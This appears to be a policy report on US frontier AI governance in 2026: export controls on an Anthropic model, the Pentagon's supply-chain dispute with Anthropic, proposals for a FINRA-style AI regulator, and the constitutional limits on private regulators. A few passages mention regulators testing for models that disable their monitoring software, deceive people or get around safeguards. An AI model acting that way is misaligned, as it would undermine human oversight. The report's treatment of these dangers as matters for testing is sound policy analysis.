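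The letter's stated legal basis had weaknesses. It cited a regulation on military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but it covered every foreign national, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes. A Canadian student using Fable 5 to write an essay needed a licence, just as a Russian intelligence officer did. The letter also relied on a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had gone through the consultation and public notice that the act requires for such controls, and what evidence would lead it to restrict a model or restore it.

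### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Customers sent requests over the internet and received answers, but never got a copy of the model. Lawyers disagree about whether anything in that exchange counts as an export.

Export controls apply most clearly to the model's weights, which are technology in the ordinary sense, so sending them abroad would be an export. But a control on the weights would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein notes that these employees might include some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

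The models' answers give the government a more promising legal basis. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a cyberweapon could meet that definition. But, as the Harvard Law Review explains, the letter did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. It required a licence for the models themselves.

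To justify a ban on all foreign users, the department probably had to argue that using a model is itself a release of technology. Its past rules make that hard to argue. In 2016 it said that a merely potential opportunity to see technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the rules to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the rules already covered remote use.

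The government's best reply is that users can extract some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed export rules exclude finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code. On 23 June, a software company sued over the controls, arguing that using a hosted model is not a release. The department lifted the controls a week later.

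The department therefore seems to have solid authority over the weights but doubtful authority over ordinary customers. This made little difference on the evening of 12 June, because a company that faces prison sentences and a deadline measured in minutes will usually obey first, even if it expects to win in court. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the case for the government as stopping the export first and settling the technical arguments afterwards. That is sensible when a delay could be disastrous and a mistake would do little harm. In this case a mistake meant cutting off a widely used product, including for people who used it to defend computer networks.

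### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone but limited the launch at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release. The delay was only twelve days, but OpenAI considered such reviews unsustainable.

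The Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to a licensing system without a statute. In its view, officials now influence what safeguards a model must have, who gets it first and when the public can use it, though no single step created this system. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that industry representatives told Politico they hesitated even to ask the White House about its policy, in case it used export controls against them.

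The argument is strongest for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Lutnick's letter explicitly required a licence. For GPT-5.6 it depends on how seriously OpenAI took an unspoken threat, which nobody outside the company can know. Two cases in a month are also weak evidence of a permanent system. Both companies' models were generally available within a fortnight after Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, spoke in late June of an "almost complete moratorium on new releases".

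"Licensing" is also slightly too generous, because a company applying for a licence can normally find out what it has to prove, and its competitors face the same rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had neither advantage while they had to wait for permission.

The administration's best defence is that it had no better tool. The June order gave officials no power to stop a release, and they had not yet built its testing process. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off letters unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI. If officials sincerely believed that a released model could help foreign hackers attack American networks, they could not realistically wait for Congress.

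This defence explains why officials chose export controls but not how they used them. Officials could have exempted Anthropic's own staff from the start, as they did two weeks later, and asked CAISI to check the Amazon report before acting. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants that power to come from a statute, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

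### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon had already used another power against Anthropic, in a dispute over how the armed forces could use its Claude models. In autumn 2025 it told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those bans too. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

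After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work that had nothing to do with the military. On 4 March Anthropic received two formal letters from the Pentagon, one under section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both laws let the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to dangers such as sabotage. Anthropic had to challenge the letters in separate courts, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains.

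In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently blocked the section 3252 designation on 27 August. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that the designation was arbitrary and violated section 3252. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable AI model, and argued only that it could not trust the company, partly because of what Anthropic had told the press. The court noted that only days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA, which would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security.

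On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the 2018 act by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent uses the military considered authorised. It said the statute was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

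The two rulings do not formally contradict each other. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions and found that the statute it was applying did not require a bad motive. Contractors still may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, because one valid designation is enough to prohibit it. The Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

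On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, and it was still pending late that month. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

A supply-chain designation threatens a company's income but cannot take its model off the market. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier, as the California court acknowledged, but it also used the designation to punish a developer for limiting dangerous uses of its own model. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now do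 the same to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. A developer that wants military customers therefore has a reason to write weaker usage rules for them.

### Speed and force without published rules

Lutnick's letter took a released frontier model off the market in one evening, which no voluntary commitment, state law or earlier executive order could do. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the power to order a halt as unproven until somebody has used it, and by that standard the Commerce Department's power is now proven. The letter also led to a quick repair, though Anthropic might have made one anyway.

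The same letter is a poor model for regular oversight because nobody outside the government knew what would trigger it. A developer can prepare for a difficult test if it knows roughly what the test measures. After June, developers knew only that a report from another company could lead to a shutdown within days of a launch.

The department also restricted one company's models but not other companies' models with apparently similar abilities. This made many people suspect that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the decision, and Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order. Allies of the administration denied any connection, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). There is no public proof of a connection. If the government had published criteria, it could have shown that it would treat any company the same way.

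Export controls are also poorly suited to the danger because they restrict access by nationality. Under the letter, an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, while a foreign engineer at Anthropic could not help repair it. Allied governments and companies lost a tool for defending their networks. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 remained available, although Anthropic found that it could reproduce the same results.

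The Atlantic Council proposes to keep the emergency power but put conditions on it. CAISI would assess the model, and the export bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The 30-day limit would not have affected Fable 5, which was available again after nineteen days. Requiring a written finding might have made a considerable difference, because CAISI would probably have compared Fable 5 with other models before anyone shut it down.

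However, one proposed condition, that officials find "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a model, looks too strict. If a model could help someone cause an irreversible disaster, officials would need to act on convincing evidence of the danger before the harm began.

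## Proposals for a FINRA-style AI regulator, April to July 2026

The export controls of June 2026 showed AI companies that the government could take a model off the market without any published rules. People had already begun proposing a more predictable regulator. Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, had proposed a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI in April. In June, Google adopted the idea in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, set out his own version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

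Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan based on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June both relied on a government agency instead of a private regulator.

### What the proposals have in common

Thomas's argument starts from competition between AI companies. His April article quotes Anthropic's reason for dropping a safety guarantee, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He says OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety tests. Compulsory membership would remove that pressure, and a statute could also protect the companies from antitrust suits when they agree on safety rules.

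Every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that coordinates work on risk. Thomas wanted Congress to make membership compulsory, put the forum under a new agency and let it write binding rules. He also saw a political bargain between the industry, which wants a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and safety advocates, who want enforceable rules, because neither side has the votes to get its way alone.

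Google, whose white paper links to Thomas's article, called its version a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Hassabis called his a "Standards Body". The name is confusing because he wants the body eventually to decide which models can enter the American market. He told Axios that it should ideally be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Altman and Musk both called the plan thoughtful, and that even Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation.

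Much less is known about Bessent's plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would give a larger role in setting safety standards to AI companies and to the Wall Street firms that fear AI-driven cyberattacks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it.

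In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed making CAISI a permanent agency that tests the most capable models before release. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic proposed legal duties for developers, with outside evaluators to check the companies' work and an agency to punish violations.

| | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan | OpenAI | Anthropic |
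|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any with a model trained on 10^26 operations or more | Developers of frontier models, with 10^26 as a first test | Any whose model reaches set benchmark scores | Not reported | Developers of the most capable models | Any above 10^25 operations that also passes a revenue or research-spending test |
| Supervisor | An agency built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another | Federal, but not named | SEC | None; CAISI does the work itself | An agency, not named |
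| Board | Independent majority of two or three | Independent and industry directors, no numbers | Independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source members | Not reported | None | None |
| Rules | SRO drafts; supervisor approves, or writes its own after a deadline | FARO writes, government can veto; no timetable | The body updates its tests, perhaps quarterly | AI and finance firms help set standards | Congress, then CAISI standards for assessors | Congress, with yearly agency review of who is covered |
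| What is tested | Models, including internal ones, and company practices | At first, whether a company follows its own framework | Cyber, biological and other dangers; deception | Not reported | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Biological, cyber, loss of control, automated research |
| A model that fails | No release; suspension or fines if released | Not stated | No US release, once review is compulsory | Not reported | Developer may still release it | Fines, a ban on new models, limits on existing ones |
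| Funding | Levy on computing providers | Industry, no formula | Mostly industry | Not reported | Congress | Not stated for the agency |

### Who would have to join

In April, Thomas suggested defining membership by a mix of computing power, revenue and research spending. By July he had provisionally settled on any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The supervising agency would update that threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. He would not let the SRO make these changes, because its members would then choose which competitors had to pay for compliance and which could vote.

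Google would start with the same number, although it considers a count of operations both too broad and too narrow. It would let either NIST or the FARO itself develop a replacement based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Hassabis would also let his proposed body choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model. Both plans therefore allow what Thomas warned against, although an independent majority on the board would reduce the danger.

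Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10^25 operations, at roughly six per parameter per token. If this were the developer's largest model, the developer would not have to join Thomas's SRO or Google's FARO, even if the model were very good at breaking into networks. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the developer, but only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

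Anthropic has since disclosed that many real models fall into this gap. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said on the same day, 4 December, that some of these models advanced the frontier. He added that a rule based only on 10^26 operations had already left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

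Anthropic would probably still have to join, because one model above the threshold makes a company a member, and "most" suggests that it has at least one. But its other models might escape review. Google would have companies vouch for each "materially new frontier model" before release, but its initial test would exclude models below 10^26. Thomas does not say whether a member's smaller models would have to pass the SRO's tests. The supervising agency could designate companies case by case, but he offers this as a remedy for newcomers who are plainly trying to evade the rules, which does not describe a company that has simply become good at training models.

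Lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for only about two years of progress if better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. McCandlish expected a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently, and he considered that reasonable.

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training, can also mislead. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that companies use it to set limits, with a lower loss being better. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, Kaplan replied that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another OpenAI model, but scored 137 on an index of abilities where o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

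Benchmarks like the ones Hassabis wants avoid this problem because they measure ability directly. However, companies can decline to run them while the scheme is voluntary. Hassabis expects developers to want the label, which he described to Axios as a "prestige kind of asset". That may work for a start-up that wants to be noticed, but Google and OpenAI have little need for the publicity. A better scheme would probably use a low computing threshold to decide which models to examine, and tests of ability to decide which ones to restrict.

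### Who would supervise

Under Thomas's proposal, the supervising agency would approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals, set the membership threshold, and examine and punish the SRO itself. It would also make the rules for open-weight models, whose distributors would not be members. An agency that could not tell a good test from a bad one would have to accept whatever the SRO proposed.

He objects to the SEC mainly because it has neither the technical staff nor the security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon, although it has more experience of supervising SROs than any other agency. He thinks the Energy Department lacks a regulatory culture and the Federal Trade Commission has too much political baggage. In April he wanted a new agency, partly so that CAISI could keep its existing job. By July he thought a new agency could take years to set up,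 and he proposed splitting CAISI instead. Its standards work would stay at NIST, and its model testers would become a separate supervisor within the Commerce Department.

CAISI has the right expertise, but it is small and has had trouble keeping a director. It would have to grow a great deal before it could supervise a private body with better-paid staff.

Kahn suggests a legal reason for choosing the SEC, which he wrongly describes as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee SROs. Other federal commissions supervise the National Futures Association and NERC under their own statutes. The SEC's authority over SROs concerns the securities business, so Congress would presumably have to extend it before the agency could supervise a regulator of AI models. Bloomberg's sources left the SEC's role unclear. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange in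 July, though both were considering a listing.

Google says that "any number of agencies" could supervise the regulator and names Commerce, Treasury and Energy. Hassabis asks only for federal oversight. Not choosing a single agency may be tactful, given the rivalry between departments over AI policy, but it leaves open whether the supervisor would understand what it was approving.

OpenAI proposes strengthening CAISI rather than setting up a private regulator. It wants Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and its own funding, with a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. CAISI would also get access to classified computers and special hiring rules like those for CHIPS for America, the government's semiconductor programme, so it could recruit quickly and pay competitively.

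Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an agency everything he wants for an SRO, including industry funding and fast procedures. He doubts it ever would, because Congress doesn't pass laws that let civil servants earn $1 million. He is probably right about that, but testing models may not require such salaries, since Britain's institute has done respected technical work as part of the government.

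Another of his arguments for a private body has become stronger since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. He explains that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervising agency will follow the politics of the White House. The president could not dismiss the board of a private SRO.

### The board and the staff

Thomas therefore says more about the board than anyone else does. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as they do at FINRA. In April he proposed a seat for each member company. In July he proposed instead that the companies together elect a smaller number of industry governors. He argued that a board with a seat for every company becomes too large once it also has an independent majority, and that a governor who needs votes from several companies is less free to promote rules that help only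 one.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates to the full board. Each candidate would need the votes of a majority of industry governors and a majority of independent governors, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The first independent governors could not be chosen this way, so Congress would have to name them or set up a committee to choose them.

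On a board with five industry governors and seven independent ones, a candidate supported by all seven independents would still lose if three industry governors objected. This procedure would produce governors whom the industry respects, as Thomas wants, but it would also give the companies a veto over the people who are supposed to keep them in check. Thomas's design gives the industry more influence on this point than FINRA does, because FINRA's member firms do not elect its public governors.

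Hassabis told Axios that most of his proposed board would be independent. He wants it to include winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Thomas would rather have people with good judgement and political skill, closer to activist investors than to eminent academics. That makes more sense for the board Thomas describes, which would approve rules and settle disputes but leave test design to the staff. Google promises only "a combination of independent directors and industry representatives", which would allow a board of ten company executives and two independent directors.

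Thomas would make the SRO's staff answer to the board, not to any company. Developers could lend employees to the committees that draft technical rules, to keep the rules up to date. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee and could warn the board directly about new dangers, as technical experts on a similar committee at NERC can. The SRO might license these officers. An officer could then lose the licence for signing a misleading safety report, or refuse to sign and take the licence to another employer.

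### Writing the rules

In Thomas's plan, the SRO's technical staff draft a rule, the board approves it, and it takes effect only if the supervising agency agrees. Thomas acknowledges that an SRO left alone would serve its members best by writing one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stopping.

His remedy is to let the supervising agency order the SRO to propose a rule on a particular subject by a deadline that Congress has set in the statute. If the SRO responds inadequately, the agency can put its own rule into effect. For example, the agency might ask for a rule on models that try to disable the software monitoring them, and the SRO might propose that each company describe whatever tests it already runs. The agency could reject this and write a rule that requires specific tests. The companies would know this, so they would have a reason to propose something serious.

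The same power could let a politically motivated agency take over the SRO's work. Thomas would therefore limit the agency's changes to subjects listed in the statute, require it to explain its decisions and take public comments on its requests, and let the SRO challenge it in court, though each of these protections also takes time.

To speed up rulemaking, his April article proposed that Congress require the agency to decide on major rules within months. Minor changes, such as an updated benchmark, would take effect at once unless the agency suspended them. FINRA also has a fast procedure, but its day-trading rule still took about twenty months. An AI regulator would therefore depend heavily on the faster procedure. But a new benchmark is a minor change only if little depends on the score. If a model had to pass a test to reach the market, replacing that test could prevent a company from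 launching a product, so the company would have a strong reason to demand the slower procedure.

Hassabis expects the body he proposes to update its tests perhaps every quarter. He doesn't say whether a government agency would have to approve each update, which could easily determine whether a quarterly schedule is realistic.

Under the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks, Congress would write the main duties into law. OpenAI's framework would start with the duties common to SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, and CAISI would add standards for private assessors. Under Anthropic's, an agency would review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and might also write more detailed rules. The basic duties would be harder to weaken or correct than an SRO's rules.

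### How review would become compulsory

Hassabis proposes that frontier developers at first share models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, the same period as in the June executive order. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models' cyber and biological abilities. It would also look for attempts by AI agents to get around safeguards or deceive people. Initially it would design the tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would create its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

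He writes that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the procedure has proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass the tests before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies.

Trying out the tests before making them compulsory is reasonable, because a bad test could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. But Hassabis doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were good enough, on what evidence or by when. The evidence could be hard to get, because if the body approves ten models and no disaster follows, its tests may be excellent or the models may never have been dangerous. Companies that prefer the voluntary stage could always ask for more proof.

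Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs the safety organisation LawZero, saw the practical case for starting this way but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory review, according to Kahn. Securities brokers could stay out of FINRA's predecessor for more than four decades, which supports Bengio's view.

The compulsory stage would also amount to licensing, which the administration had disclaimed in the June order. Hassabis does not mention legislation, but a private body would probably need it to keep a model off the American market.

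Google's proposal is more cautious than its AI chief's. At first the FARO would not test models. Professional audit firms would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. They would report to the FARO in confidence, after giving the developer a chance to correct any problems. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. Developers might have to submit their models to an audit, but only after the FARO had adopted technical standards.

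Since California already punishes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, the early FARO would mainly add an outside auditor and a signed statement. Even the auditor might be optional, since Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as "voluntary" when he introduced the plan on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

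OpenAI's proposal would make testing compulsory sooner but give it less force. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate those models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself how to proceed. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement by underfunding CAISI.

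The OpenAI plan is stronger on systems that the public never sees. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine the models that developers use internally and how much AI has begun to speed up its own development. A test required only before public release would miss both.

Anthropic proposes that developers be required to hire independent evaluators within six months of the law's passage. The evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and would publish their own review. Anthropic acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones at random.

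### What would happen to a model that failed

Thomas's April article gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. Its developer must submit the results of further tests before releasing it. If those results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or keep the model off the market. If the developer releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the company. If the SRO does nothing, the supervising agency can sue.

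In July Thomas called enforcement the least developed part of the existing proposals and substantially expanded his own. The staff who enforce the rules would be separate from the staff who design the tests. He gives no reason, but one may be that people are slow to admit flaws in a test they wrote. The enforcement staff would audit how a company chooses its data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests.

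If a company disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on how to fix the problem. Formal hearings would be rare. A company that lost one could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. Penalties would increase with the offence:

- a borderline model might need extra tests;
- a company that repeatedly broke the rules might face closer monitoring;
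- for a major violation, the supervising agency could suspend a released model or impose a large fine.

The SRO and the agency would both have the power to enforce the rules. Thomas expects the SRO to handle lighter penalties and the agency heavier ones, mostly because the agency would have limited staff. In April he also suggested that the worst offenders could lose their ability to operate, as an expelled broker does, but he did not repeat this in July.

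Thomas thinks AI companies that help run an SRO would want it to punish a rival that broke its rules, because each rule costs some companies more than others and there will usually be a member that gains from strict enforcement. That seems plausible when one company has broken a rule, but less so when all of them find the rule expensive. He therefore adds a legal duty for the SRO to enforce its rules, and lets the agency punish it for neglecting that duty.

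He does not say whether a model would stay off the market during an appeal, or how long an appeal could take. Craig Taddonio's appeal to the SEC lasted more than four years, and a frontier model may be out of date within one. If the model stays available during a long appeal, the company gets most of what it wanted even if it loses, but if the model is withheld, it may be obsolete by the time the company wins. A regulator of frontier models would need appeals that finish in weeks, and probably a separate procedure for emergencies.

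Anthropic offers a choice of enforcement systems. Under the main one, an agency could act when a developer had not published the required reports, when its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or when either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more covered models until it had corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Fines for failing to test, publish or report would increase with the developer's worldwide revenue, so they would be a heavier penalty for a large developer than the $1 million maximum in SB 53.

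Legislators could then require the agency to ask a court for each penalty, with temporary measures for imminent dangers. They might also forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. The second limit would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would also prevent the agency from acting on a danger it had noticed if the developer and its evaluator had both overlooked it.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model from the first day. The company is less definite in its framework, where it says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but legislators could begin with something lighter.

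Google and Hassabis leave most details of enforcement and appeals unspecified. Google does not say what the FARO could do to a company that gave a false assurance about a model. Hassabis would refuse market access to a model that failed, but he specifies no penalty for releasing it anyway and no way to appeal.

### What a regulator might cost

Every plan for a private regulator that addresses funding would take most of the money from industry, but only Thomas explains how. He estimates that a good AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year. The budget below uses his figure for engineers' pay and assumptions for everything else.

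| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 200 engineers at $1 million each | $200 million |
| 200 auditors, lawyers and other staff at $300,000 each | $60 million |
| Computing power for tests, secure buildings and other overheads | $140 million |
| Total | $400 million |

This is about a quarter of FINRA's operating revenue in 2025 and 40 times CAISI's budget. CAISI's entire budget would pay for only ten such engineers. If a dozen companies shared the cost equally, each would pay about $33 million, which is small compared with the billions of dollars that Thomas says computing for frontier models already costs.

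Thomas would fund the SRO through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. He would not charge the developers directly, because a regulator that depends on a dozen companies may hesitate to upset the largest. The SRO would set its own budget with the supervising agency's approval, and Congress would fix a minimum and a maximum for the levy as a percentage of spending on computing.

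That percentage could be very low. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects capital spending on AI to total about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, an average of $1.27 trillion a year. A budget of $400 million is about 0.03 per cent of that annual figure, or $320 for every $1 million spent. Limits of 0.02 and 0.05 per cent would let the SRO raise roughly $250 million to $630 million a year.

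The estimate is only a rough guide to how much spending the levy could cover. It includes buildings and power supplies, and it measures what companies invest, whereas Thomas would tax what customers spend on computing. If the levy applied to only a tenth of that amount, the rate would have to be about 0.3 per cent, or $3,200 for every $1 million, which customers would still barely notice.

The levy would not make the regulator fully independent of the companies it oversees. Google sells computing power and develops frontier models, and Amazon supplies Anthropic and invests in it. A minimum rate set by Congress would protect the regulator more than the choice of who pays, because no company could threaten to cut its budget.

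### What could begin without a statute

Thomas believes his SRO needs an act of Congress to make membership compulsory and its rules binding. He suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The agreement would protect them from antitrust law while they set up an early version of the SRO. This early body would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI, and the government could refuse to buy AI from companies that didn't follow the approved guidelines. OpenAI separately proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that nobody has evaluated.

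Government contracts are valuable enough to attract most large American developers. But a company could ignore the arrangement if it sold only to private customers or valued an early release more than the contracts.

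## Constitutional objections to a private AI regulator, August 2026 onward

Congress could make membership of an AI regulator compulsory, but the Constitution limits the power it can give to a private body. Critics raised this problem within weeks of the plans from Google and Hassabis. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues that Congress cannot copy FINRA because FINRA is itself unconstitutional. A week later, Frazier argued that Congress could use private experts to test AI models but should leave the power to punish companies with the government.

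### Who has the last word on the rules

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a government agency keeps control. Two Supreme Court cases about coal set the doctrine's limits. A 1935 statute let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), objecting that some producers could impose terms on competitors with opposing interests.

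Congress then gave boards of coal producers a smaller role. The boards proposed minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this arrangement because the boards worked under the commission's authority and the commission decided the prices.

The Court applied the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private non-profit corporation helps the Federal Communications Commission run a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), written for a later case, the Court accepted this because the corporation has to follow the commission's rules and anyone who objects to a decision can ask the commission to decide afresh. The ruling gives supporters of a private AI regulator only limited help,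 because the corporation mostly bills telephone companies and pays out subsidies, which is much milder than keeping a company's main product off the market.

An AI body's rules can pass the constitutional test fairly easily. Suppose the body proposes that every frontier model undergo a particular hacking test. If the supervising agency can reject or rewrite the proposal because it prefers another test, the arrangement resembles the one in *Sunshine Anthracite*. If the agency can check only whether the proposal fits the statute, a court would probably strike the arrangement down. Thomas's plan, which lets the agency write its own rule when the SRO's is inadequate, is constitutionally safer than Google's, which mentions only a veto. But a veto might be enough if officials could use it for any reason.

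### The conflicting rulings on horse racing

Punishing companies is harder to delegate to a private regulator than writing rules for them. The best evidence comes from the lawsuits over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), the private body that regulates horse racing under Federal Trade Commission oversight.

In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, issued the ruling that led Congress to let the commission rewrite HISA's rules. Before that change, when people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the commission could only reply that it had no power to second-guess HISA. *Off to the Races* (2026), a review of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that all three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking system have upheld it.

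Courts disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the enforcement powers of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) violate the private nondelegation doctrine. HISA can investigate people, demand their records, search their premises, fine them and sue them, all without the Federal Trade Commission's permission. The commission can review a penalty afterwards, but the court said that this is too late. Some people settle, so the commission never reviews their cases.

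The court compared HISA to a club of car enthusiasts that a city allows to stop speeding drivers and write tickets. Even if the police reviewed each fine later, everyone would say that the club was enforcing the law. The court also described the real case of a vet who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the vet received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice. The commission declined to review the case.

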